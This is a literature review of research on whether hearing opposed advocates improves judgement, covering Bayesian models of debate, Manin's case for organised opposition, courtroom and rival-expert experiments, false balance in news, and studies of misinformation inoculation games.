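When r is 60%, debates carry some information, but a judge who always sides with the winner gets 10 more claims in every 100 wrong than one who ignores the debates. A judge who uses Bayes' rule but can answer only "true" or "false" does no better than the one who ignores them, because he still thinks the claim is more likely true than not even when its advocate loses. The result of a single debate can change his answer only if r is higher than his initial confidence. People who already have a fairly reliable view may therefore lose no accuracy by ignoring debates.

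At 90%, the same habit adds 20 wrong answers in every 100. It can do harm even at 60% if the judge needs a particular level of confidence. If a surgeon operates only when she is at least 65% sure, a single lost debate should stop her, because it should lower her belief from 0.70 to 0.61. Weak evidence also accumulates. After three defeats in independent debates, a belief of 0.70 should fall to about 0.41. But three debates in which the same people repeat the same arguments provide hardly more evidence than one.

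### Why not make a habit of it?

Alexander does not recommend ignoring all arguments. He says he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. This fits the arithmetic, because r varies with the subject, the arguers and the judge. Someone who can't assess an argument about Bronze Age pottery may be good at assessing one about a leaking roof.

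He does think most people should ignore arguments most of the time, since a clever talker could otherwise lead them into anything. How well that policy works depends on the beliefs people start with. He points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to someone who grew up among believers, and on his theory that person would be right to resist it. A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Nearly everyone involved had convincing arguments, and the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, wrote no opinion. Butler may have been right because he ignored clever arguments. But once eugenics was the conventional view, ignoring arguments would have helped to keep it in place.

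The habit also depends on other people not sharing it. Alexander trusts archaeologists because they have spent years on arguments he can't follow. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until institutions have evaluated them. He accepts that people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but says they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

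Someone who has stopped listening to debates won't notice when they become more reliable. He could check by following a few debates on questions whose answers he can look up afterwards, and counting how often the right side persuades him. If he never checks, his reasonable response to bad evidence turns into general distrust.

Ignoring particular kinds of material may be better than ignoring argument altogether. *evidence under adversarial conditions*, a forum post by an investor, compares the stock market information he refuses to consider with the things courts forbid lawyers to tell juries. One of his examples is an article that praised Enron, the energy company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal, as a model of innovation. He can exclude stories like that one and still read a company's accounts.

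### Manin's case for organised opposition

If everyone waits for somebody else to examine the arguments, perhaps nobody will. Manin (2017) argues in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* that democracies should therefore organise opposition instead of just allowing it. Courts have to hear both sides before they decide, and he wants a similar principle in politics.

Manin rejects Mill's view that free speech would bring out the opposing arguments, because people like approval and tend to keep quiet when they sense that the group leans the other way. He thinks diversity is not enough either. He imagines an assembly whose members differ in class, education and beliefs but all fear the same danger. If they discuss whether to give the police more powers, each member will contribute a different reason for expanding those powers, and few will mention the drawbacks. Mill praised the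 Catholic Church for listening to a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. Manin replies that the Church required a devil's advocate rather than merely allowing one, so it heard objections that nobody might otherwise have raised. Ancient Athens did something similar when it elected five citizens to defend any law that someone proposed to replace.

Manin gives four reasons for debate, and better decisions are only one of them. He also thinks that debates bring together people who otherwise talk only to their own side, and that citizens can more easily understand a choice between two policies. Finally, he thinks debate treats the losing minority with respect, because they hear reasons for the decision they must obey, and the majority learns that its opponents had reasons too. Manin offers it as a reasonable guess, not a finding, that this will make the majority less likely to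 think its opponents stupid or malicious. Critics of debate fear the opposite effect on onlookers.

In one experiment he cites, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same documents about its effects, and both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. He takes this to show that contrary arguments need extra emphasis. It could also mean that people who already have a side will use a debate to strengthen it, which would count against his argument. Unlike the judge in a lawsuit, citizens are parties to the dispute they are deciding.

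Until 1987, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial public issues. Some stations avoided controversy so that nobody could sue them, and lawyers kept arguing over what counted as an opposing view. Manin instead proposes voluntary debates, each on a single question, run by foundations or think tanks outside election periods. Speakers would have to declare their interests, and their careers should play no part. He wants them to argue opposing cases without much reward for winning, whereas in the economists' models advocates produce evidence because they want to win.

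### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

People may not cooperate in a debate even when there is no reward for winning. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people who argue with no judge and no prize. Both want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds.

In the simplest version they disagree about three propositions, each true or false, which makes eight possible sets of beliefs. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out every set in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose own set has just become untenable moves to the nearest one that remains. Debaters choose what kinds of argument to make, or refuse to argue at all. At the end, each has a payoff of

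u = w·v − d

where v is the number of true beliefs the debater holds, d is the number of times the debater changed his or her mind about a proposition, and w is how much a true belief is worth compared with a change of mind.

Starting beliefs are random, so a debater who refuses to argue expects 1.5 true beliefs out of three. A debate that makes all three beliefs true adds another 1.5. If each true belief is worth w = 2.5 changes of mind, the debate is worth having only if it takes fewer than 3.75 changes on average. When w is low, both debaters do best to refuse, which Handfield and colleagues describe as agreeing to disagree. Mutual refusal remains a stable outcome even when w is high, because neither person can debate alone.

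At intermediate values of w, each debater is tempted to let the other make the arguments that lead to the truth fastest. These arguments start from premises the speaker believes and reach conclusions he rejects, so they force him to change position. If one debater argues this way, the other can choose arguments less likely to upset his own beliefs and still benefit as false positions disappear. Together they learn a little less than they would if both made the faster arguments.

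Caring more about the truth does not always help. For some values of w, no single strategy is best, so debaters switch unpredictably between strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. This is stable only if each debater's mix gives the opponent no reason to prefer one reply over another. When the opponent starts to care more about the truth, a debater has to frustrate that wish more often to keep the opponent indifferent, and both end up with fewer true beliefs. This happens only in a narrow range of w, and real people may not calculate so precisely.

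The risk of mistakes also affects whether the debaters argue. If they sometimes accept an invalid argument, that argument can rule out the truth, and later arguments may then lead them further from it. When errors are frequent, refusing to argue is the best choice over much of the model's range, unless the debaters care a great deal about the truth. Alexander came to the same conclusion about ancient history after reading several rounds of argument over Velikovsky's theories.

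## Do people judge more accurately after hearing opposed advocates?

Models of debate have to assume how judges treat what they hear, but since the 1970s researchers have also tested this with people acting as judges. In the experiments that measured accuracy, people judged much more accurately after rival experts had exchanged reasons, or when the experts faced a penalty for lying. It hardly helped when two experts just contradicted each other without giving reasons. We can learn less about accuracy from earlier experiments on courtroom procedure, because they used a case with no correct verdict.

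### Does a second advocate protect a judge from prejudice?

In English-speaking countries, each side in a trial questions its own witnesses and the other side then cross-examines them. In most of continental Europe, trials follow what legal scholars call inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge reads a file on the case and then does most of the questioning. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, warns that a judge who has read the file already has a theory of what happened, and may be more receptive to testimony that fits it. A judge who only listens to two advocates can stay undecided for longer.

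In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether hearing opposed advocates protects against prejudice. College students judged a man who had used force after someone attacked him in a tavern. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that he had acted in lawful self-defence and 25 suggesting that he had not. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all 50. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" read the favourable ones. The researchers had prejudiced half of the judges beforehand by describing similar cases, in most of which the force was unlawful.

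The procedure made no clear difference to the verdicts of unprejudiced judges. Prejudiced judges found the man guilty more often when one person read out all the facts than when opposed advocates presented them. This difference was largest halfway through, when the judges had heard only the facts against him.

In a review of Thibaut and Walker's book of their collected experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what a partisan tells them but assume that a single presenter is balanced. But judges who discounted both sides equally would have less evidence to counter their original prejudice, so it should influence them more. The explanation works better if prejudice distorts judgement by making people too quick to accept facts that fit it.

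The tavern case had no right answer, so Thibaut and his colleagues could not use it to connect prejudice with mistaken verdicts, as they did. Damaska points out that the judges who followed their prejudice may have been correct. The experiment measured how readily people convict, but could not measure how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. The judges also had to choose between lawful and unlawful, so they could not answer that the evidence was too evenly balanced to decide.

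Damaska adds that a procedure can prevent false convictions without making verdicts more accurate overall, since it may also acquit more of the guilty. Many people would still prefer such a procedure because they think punishing the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty.

The experiment also differed from a real trial. The judges had to take every statement as true, so the readings were closer to closing speeches than to evidence. The inquisitorial judge only listened, although questioning by the judge is central to the continental system.

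### Which lawyers look hardest for evidence?

Advocates may help a judge by finding facts that nobody else would have looked for. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, using another tavern fight. The students had five chances to buy facts about the case with points, and each fact took more points than the last. They believed the points they had left would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

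Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student found to favour that student's side.

Partisans searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not clearly differ. The economists' case for paying rival advocates assumes that people search only if the result affects their pay, which doesn't fit very well with the neutral lawyers' willingness to search at their own expense. However, law students in a short experiment may be more conscientious than professional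 investigators.

Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. Neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mixture they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students up to see what a judge would receive from both lawyers together:

| Facts found that favour the client | Presented by two neutral lawyers | Presented by the client's partisan and a neutral lawyer | Presented by two partisans |
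|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | about 64% |

Two partisans made lopsided evidence look more balanced, mostly because the one with the weaker case bought more facts. When facing another partisan, a partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 would have been favourable. A partisan with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 would have been favourable. If each presented only the favourable facts, the judge would see a split of about 35% to 65%.

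This correction is useful if the first facts found were unrepresentative, but if they gave a fair picture, it makes a strong case look weaker than it is. A judge who knew about the pattern could allow for it, but in the experiment by Esponda and Vespa almost nobody adjusted properly for a biased selection of information. The judge did not get more facts either, as every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average.

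Facing an opponent may make an advocate slightly more candid. Students playing partisan lawyers passed on a few more unfavourable facts when the other lawyer was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues think the students wanted so badly to win that they misread some damaging facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact would rather reveal it first. Criminal defence lawyers often ask their own clients about previous convictions for this reason. If they are right, the rivalry itself helped the judge.

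Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that real lawyers put extra work into their weakest cases. The students had only one case each, but an overworked public defender may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a client with better prospects.

### What partisan lawyers do to witnesses

In the tavern experiments, lawyers could hide facts but not change them, whereas a witness's account can change. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, showed a film of a fight to 52 people in one study and 51 in another. A student playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer then interviewed each witness, who testified a week after seeing the film.

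Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The effect depended heavily on the lawyer's personality, and those who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often ended up with testimony that hurt their client. The slant also influenced people who heard the testimony without knowing about the interviews, changing both their view of the facts and whom they held responsible.

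Witness coaching is a problem for Milgrom and Roberts' argument that opponents will reveal whatever the other side leaves out, because the argument requires evidence that nobody can forge. Coached witnesses aren't necessarily lying. Damaska explains that they may fill gaps in their memory with what the lawyer seems to expect and later remember these additions as things they saw, so the opposing lawyer can't reveal the original memory.

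Cross-examination might expose some of the slant. But Damaska thinks it can also make a reliable witness look doubtful, and quotes Judge Frankel, who compared it to weapons "equally lethal for heroes and villains". To the extent that Frankel was right, cross-examination makes a jury less willing to believe witnesses without helping it tell which ones to believe. Sheppard and Vidmar did not test this. They accept that real trials may have safeguards that their simulation lacked, but they also think trained lawyers would influence witnesses more than their students did.

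### When the decisive fact stays hidden

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, compared how people divided a sum of money under adversarial and inquisitorial procedures when neither side produced the fact that would settle the case. Those in the adversarial version were more likely to split the money equally.

An equal split is probably the closest a judge in a dispute over money can come to suspending judgement. It is reasonable if the judge has learned nothing about who is right. But one party's silence can be informative, as with the car seller who won't show the inspector's report, and a judge who always splits the money ignores that information. The economist Shin had predicted that judges would respond to missing facts in systematically different ways under the two procedures, but Block and Parker found that their participants didn't reason as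 he had proposed.

### Rival experts who may lie

Measuring judges' accuracy requires questions with known answers. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave 324 students two-choice problems from the SAT, a US university admissions test. For each problem, they picked two students to be experts and showed them the right answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each of the other students who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The second expert's payments were reversed. Each expert then recommended "a" or "b", truthfully or not.

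The other students acted as judges. They knew the experts were opponents but not which one was on their side. They had 60 seconds per problem. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group did the problems without any advice.

In some versions, experts paid a fine whenever they lied. In others, the experimenters checked the recommendations either always or half of the time, and silently replaced any false ones with the truth. In the versions where experts gave reasons, each had up to three turns to explain an answer and reply to the opponent, and the judges read the whole exchange before deciding. The table compares some of these versions with the control group.

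| What the judges received | Change in chance of a right answer (percentage points) | Change in earnings per problem (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | +14 | +6 |
| Recommendations, checked half of the time | +23 | +1 |
| Recommendations and an exchange of reasons | +44 | +13 |
| Recommendations, with a $1 fine for lying | +51 | +23 |
| Recommendations, with a $15 fine for lying | +56 | +29 |

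The first two changes in earnings are small enough to be due to chance, and the 14-point gain in accuracy is on the borderline.

The two columns differ because judges could decline to answer. Accuracy counts a blank as a mistake, but a blank costs the judge no money. Suppose a judge who used to leave 20 problems blank starts to guess at them. About 10 of the guesses will be right, so accuracy goes up, but the other 10 will be wrong and cancel the extra earnings. This seems to be roughly what happened when the experimenters checked half of the time. Judges got many more problems right but earned almost no more, so they had probably become more willing to answer without becoming much better at choosing. With fines, both measures rose strongly, which is good evidence that judges chose better. The result for reasons falls in between. Part of the 44-point gain probably came from judges leaving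 fewer blanks, but the higher earnings show that they also chose better.

### Disagreement without reasons

Recommendations alone helped mainly when the two experts agreed. Judges who received two true recommendations were 37 percentage points more likely to be right than those who received conflicting ones. Judges who received conflicting recommendations did not clearly do better than the control group.

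This surprised Boudreau and McCubbins. In theory, judges who couldn't tell which expert to trust should have ignored both, since the hostile one had nothing to gain by helping them. The judges seem to have assumed that two opponents who say the same thing are telling the truth. They were nearly always right, because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. The experts' unsupported statements were therefore most useful when the two agreed.

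When the experts had to give reasons, the friendly one always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so the judges never saw them agree. The judges still improved. The reasons themselves must have helped, presumably because a judge can find the mistake in a piece of algebra even without being able to work out the answer. Evidence in a trial is often harder to check. A juror who hears two experts disagree about a fingerprint may have no way to test either explanation.

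In mathematics, weaker students needed the experts' reasons more than stronger students did. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared students who had scored above and below the median on the mathematics part of the SAT. When conflicting experts gave no reasons, the weaker students earned 7 cents per problem, compared with 9 cents without experts, while the stronger students earned 19 cents, compared with 16 without. When the experts exchanged reasons freely, the weaker students earned 27 cents and the stronger ones 34.

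The weaker students clearly gained a lot from hearing reasons, but Boudreau and McCubbins go too far in concluding that reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger students. When experts had to pay $1 each time they gave a reason, the stronger students earned 35 cents and the weaker ones 24. This 11-cent gap is no longer statistically significant, but it is almost as wide as the 12-cent gap without reasons. Reasons also left a gap between easy problems and hard ones, meaning those that most of the control group had failed to solve. This second gap matters for using debate on questions that judges can't answer alone.

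### Why did small fines work?

The hostile expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 judges, so a $1 fine should often have been worth paying. Yet the $1 fine increased honesty about as much as a $15 fine did, and judges' decisions improved by similar amounts. Perhaps a small fine was enough because most experts disliked lying or doubted that the lie would fool many people. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that small fines would deter a company with millions of dollars at stake.

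The experimenters could easily detect the lies they fined, because they knew every answer. In court, a witness risks prosecution for perjury only if someone can prove the testimony false. The versions with random checks are closer to the situation in court. Checking half of the time had no clear effect on the experts' honesty until Boudreau and McCubbins added a fine of $1 or $2 for experts they caught lying.

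Judges didn't always follow advice that they knew to be true. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau with a single expert, the experimenters corrected every false recommendation before passing it on, and judges still got only 83% of the problems right. The reason may have been boredom, mistakes or wanting to see what would happen, rather than general distrust. Judges and experts who had behaved oddly under guaranteed checking gave those explanations when Boudreau and McCubbins talked to them informally.

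### Would one adviser have done as well?

The judges in these experiments judged more accurately than people who had no advice, but they may not have needed two opposing advisers. If a fine makes every expert honest, one expert is enough, because a second would only repeat the same answer.

An experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari compared decisions made after hearing from one informed person with decisions made after hearing from two with conflicting interests. The informed people could misreport what they knew, but doing so carried a cost. Adding a second informed person did not improve decisions, and it left the informed people worse off. The two sent their reports privately, so presumably neither could point out what was wrong with the other's.

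Exchanging reasons may be different, since an opponent can show the judge exactly where an argument fails. A test would give some judges a single expert who explains an answer, and others two experts who explain and reply to each other, with the same problems and the same amount to read. The single expert would sometimes have to argue for a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues' consultancy arm works this way, so comparing debate with consultancy is a better measure of the value of an opponent than comparing debate with no advice.

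The case for hearing opposed advocates is strongest when judges can check the reasons themselves. A partisan may also help by searching harder when the first evidence is misleading, and a second advocate may keep a prejudiced judge from deciding too soon. However, the experiments on these two effects didn't measure whether the final verdicts were right. There is much less reason to expect a benefit when the judge can't follow the arguments and the two sides merely contradict each other.

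### Which procedure do people trust?

People may prefer adversarial procedure even where it doesn't make judges more accurate. In one experiment that Diamond and Zeisel review, participants were accused of illegal business espionage in a simulated trial, and both they and observers preferred the adversarial version. In another, college students from the United States, England, France and Germany all chose it over the alternatives, although France and Germany use inquisitorial procedure.

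In a further experiment, participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on their side and when they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Each feature added about the same amount to their satisfaction. Onlookers' satisfaction depended only on the number of lawyers. They seem to have wanted two people to speak, whether or not either was a partisan.

Diamond and Zeisel question how far these preferences apply outside the laboratory. College students may be less willing than other adults to leave a decision to a judge. The reviewers also call some of the inquisitorial versions "parodies of the real world", such as one in which the judge alone decided when to stop collecting facts. Actual European trials have lawyers on both sides, who may ask their own questions after the judge has finished.

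The preference may also depend on who wins. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice an adversarial procedure had produced depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not. If losers think less of the adversarial version, as seems likely, a court could decide correctly and still leave them believing that the truth never came out.

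## Do public disputes and training in spotting tricks make people distrust everything?

A trial ends in a verdict, but people who follow a political or scientific dispute in the news may never learn who was right. Experiments suggest that this leaves some of them less confident that they could find out, but not that it makes them distrust everything. There is stronger evidence that programmes that teach people to recognise misinformation cause general distrust, although researchers who develop these programmes dispute this evidence.

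### News that leaves the question open

Reporters often quote both sides of a factual dispute without checking either. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The Truth* (2011) describes an experiment by Raymond Pingree, who studies communication, on how this affects readers. He gave each of 538 college students one of four versions of an invented news story about a health care bill. In every version, opponents said that the bill would cost far more than the official estimate and would duplicate Medicaid, an existing public insurance programme. Two of the versions also included facts that showed which side was correct.

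The students then said, among other things, whether they could "figure out the facts behind most political disputes" if they wanted to. Among students interested in health care, those who had read an unresolved version were less confident of this than those who had read a resolved one. Every version contained a dispute, so the unresolved stories may have lowered confidence or the added facts may have raised it. Pingree speculated that readers who lose confidence may stop following politics or put up with dishonest politicians, but he did not test this.

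Doubting one's ability to find the truth is also different from having a high acceptance threshold. A reader who thinks she could never check a politician's figures might reject all such figures or believe whatever her own party tells her.

Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014) followed up with *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs*, which tested what happens when a journalist judges disputed claims. According to a summary by the American Press Institute, 436 undergraduates read about how a protest against a company got out of hand. Half read three extra paragraphs in which the journalist assessed the competing claims, upholding some from each side and rejecting others. These students had more accurate beliefs afterwards, whatever their politics. They also found the article slightly more credible and less biased, rating it 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.2 for the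 version without those paragraphs.

But students who had little interest in the issues became less confident that they could find the truth in politics when the journalist adjudicated. Perhaps a split verdict was harder to follow than a dispute that one side won. Their lower confidence may even have been more accurate, if they had overrated their ability to check political claims. Researchers could test this by asking readers to settle a few disputes themselves and comparing the results with their stated confidence.

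### False balance and manufactured controversy

A news report creates false balance when it gives two sides equal space although nearly all experts agree with one. In an experiment reported in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, people who read falsely balanced articles about climate change gave lower estimates of how much climate scientists agree, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The articles did not clearly change readers' own acceptance of global warming, their trust in climate scientists or their support for climate policies. The articles seem to have misled readers about the level of expert agreement without making them distrust the experts.

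Some organisations create this impression on purpose, which scholars call manufactured controversy. Morin's *To debate or not debate?* describes the standard example, the tobacco industry. Cigarette manufacturers knew by the mid-twentieth century that smoking was linked to cancer, but they continued to encourage doubt about the link into the twenty-first.

Tobacco companies often aim to delay a law, which does not require convincing anyone that smoking is safe. If voters think scientists are still arguing, politicians can say it is too early to act. The companies therefore benefit when people suspend judgement. Sextus Empiricus also built up the weaker side of a question to make people suspend judgement, but his purpose was to bring calm. American campaigners against the theory of evolution have taken a similar approach with bills that would require teachers to present "creation science"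 as an alternative. Such a bill can make the question look open even if few pupils become creationists.

A public debate may help these campaigns by giving each side one speaker and equal time. In 2014 the science presenter Bill Nye debated Ken Ham, the head of a creationist organisation, before an online audience of nearly 750,000. Critics complained that Nye had given creationism a platform.

Morin tested this worry with 208 students at a university in the western United States. Each student read part of a real debate on climate change, evolution or genetically modified food. Morin had edited the debates so that the sceptic appeared as a scientist, a politician, a religious figure or the president of an organisation. Students answered the same questions before and after reading, on a scale from 1 to 7.

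Students who read the debate about modified food became more inclined to think the food is safe (from 4.1 to 4.5) and more certain that scientists agree it is (from 4.5 to 5.0). Those who read the evolution debate became more certain that scientists accept evolution (from 4.1 to 4.6), but their own belief in it did not clearly change. The climate debate had no clear effect on any measure. Across all three topics, students' opinion of scientists' honesty and competence stayed at about 5.2. The sceptic's title also made no clear difference, although some groups were too small to show one.

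These results are reassuring about trust in scientists, but they don't show that the arguments themselves helped. Morin added a sentence to every transcript saying that scientists generally agree. That sentence could explain the gains, or hide some harm done by the rest of the debate. The study also measured belief in claims that scientists accept, so students who had become more credulous would have looked like better judges, whereas a study that counts only rejected falsehoods would favour students who had become more distrustful.

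The students also read the debates instead of watching them. Television viewers see raised voices and interruptions as well as disagreement, so if they think less of politicians afterwards, the rudeness may be to blame. To separate the effects of rudeness and disagreement, an experimenter would have to show the same arguments in a polite version and a rude one.

### Warnings about misinformation

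In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to see whether warning people about falsehoods also makes them doubt true claims. Everyone outside a control group saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, either in a standard version or in one the researchers had redesigned, hoping it would cause less distrust. All participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

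The table gives the American results, as changes in the average rating compared with the control group.

| What participants saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that stress who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that stress the claim itself (redesigned) | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting bias (redesigned) | no clear change | −0.10 |
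| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, with a note that misinformation is not widespread (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Ordinary news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true and false claims by nearly the same amount, much like the "suspicion" training in the worked example. Tips for spotting bias did worse because they made people doubt true claims without clearly reducing belief in false ones. The redesigned versions were not clearly better than the standard ones.

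The fact-checks did best, and in the United States they were the only posts that widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. Higham and colleagues criticise this measure, so it may overstate or understate the improvement. Still, a fact-check resembles the refereeing in Pingree's second experiment, because readers learn whether a particular claim is right. People who see general coverage of misinformation learn that falsehoods are circulating but have to guess which claims are false.

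In Poland, four of the six kinds of post made people doubt true claims, while only the fact-checks reduced belief in false ones. No kind of post clearly widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, and ordinary coverage of misinformation narrowed it. None of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

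Most of the posts did not affect trust in journalists, scientists, the government or other institutions. People can also come to distrust some sources without distrusting others. Thorson (2024) found that reading news about misinformation made people trust news on social media less but trust print news more, with no measurable effect on political trust. Most of this coverage blames social media, and readers apparently accepted that.

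### Games that teach manipulation

Some psychologists have tried to teach people the tricks of misinformation by having them practise them. In *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played, the player tries to win followers by spreading falsehoods. The game rewards six techniques, including impersonating people, inventing conspiracies, discrediting opponents and provoking outrage. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, people who meet a weak form of a misleading argument can better resist a strong one later, as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

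The first studies of the game reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. Two of these experiments, published in 2021, used 18 fake headlines and only three true ones, and left the true ones out of the main analysis.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. They used ROC curves to separate people's ability to tell true news from false from a general tendency to call headlines false. The ability to tell them apart rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 in control groups, who played Tetris or nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.57 among players and only 0.16 in the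 control groups, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The control groups rated the same headlines as the players, but their suspicion rose much less. An excess of fake headlines therefore can't fully explain the players' increased suspicion, although *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests it may inflate scepticism in such studies.

The reanalysis gives stronger evidence that the games raise the acceptance threshold than that they fail to improve discrimination. The estimated gain in discrimination over the control groups is 0.08, but the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the games could have made discrimination slightly worse or improved it by a worthwhile amount.

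One study in India, with 1,002 participants, found a much larger improvement of 0.45. However, all the participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and gave half the two sets in reverse order. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and the acceptance threshold did not clearly change either. Their sample was too small to detect a very slight improvement.

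Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game may not help people tell true news from false because both use some of the same techniques. Reputable newspapers, for example, publish highly polarised coverage. Learning to spot a trick helps a judge only if the trick is more common in false claims than in true ones. The same problem could arise in debate, where a student who learns that attacks on an opponent's character are a sign of a bad argument will misjudge an attack on an opponent who really has been lying.

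### The reply from inoculation researchers

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to the criticism using the same kind of measure as the critics. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to reject news in general. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, had also co-written the first evaluation of *Bad News*.

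In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says this reply shifted his view towards thinking that inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the fake headlines in these experiments shared unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, participants could have learned to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind would not correct this.

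Another large analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. "Prebunking" means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more reluctant to believe both true and false claims, but no better at telling them apart.

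A third, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies and is more favourable. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in true information by 0.20, whereas general distrust would have lowered both. But the analysis covers many kinds of inoculation, and Seabrooke and colleagues note that belief in true news mostly fell in the studies it shares with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis. The games may therefore be more likely than other forms of inoculation to cause general distrust.

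Two experiments suggest that other forms of training can do some good. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one inoculation made people slightly better at recognising false claims that favour delaying climate action, and had no meaningful effect on how they judged true ones. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 50-second videos helped people distinguish manipulative posts from others, while 20-second versions mostly did not. Recognising manipulation doesn't show that a post is false, though, since a charity may use its most upsetting photograph to raise money for a real famine.

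Inoculation researchers have also tried to improve the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues had some people do exercises with feedback after playing *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in one experiment with 2,558 participants, people who only played the game became more inclined to reject headlines, by 0.35 standard deviations, and got no better at telling true from false. Those who also did the exercises shifted towards rejection by only 0.16 and improved at telling true from false by 0.06. That improvement is tiny, but the exercises seem to have limited the shift towards rejecting headlines.

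In the analysis of 30 experiments, feedback had no clear effect, but paying people for accuracy made them better at telling true news from false without making them more or less inclined to believe news in general. Payment doesn't teach people about misinformation, so presumably they can judge news better when they try harder. Jeklic's law students likewise gave less biased estimates when they could lose their jobs over a mistake.

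### Do these findings apply to formal debate?

In most of these experiments, neither side had to reply to the other. Pingree's readers saw the two sides' claims next to each other, which is closer to the recommendations given without reasons in Boudreau and McCubbins' experiments than to the exchanges of reasons that helped judges there. A formal debate in which each side must reply to the other gives onlookers more information for judging the claims, so it may damage their confidence less than an unresolved news story does.

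Formal debates also often end with a decision, as medieval disputations did with the master's determination. Pingree's second experiment suggests that a decision with reasons can make onlookers' beliefs more accurate, at least when the referee is right. But the judge at a debating tournament decides which team argued better, not whether the motion is true, and an election debate usually has no judge. Onlookers may leave either event as unsure as the students who read about the unresolved health care bill. An experimenter could show people the same debate with a verdict on the facts, a verdict on the speakers' skill or no verdict, and then ask them to judge a mixture of true and false claims.

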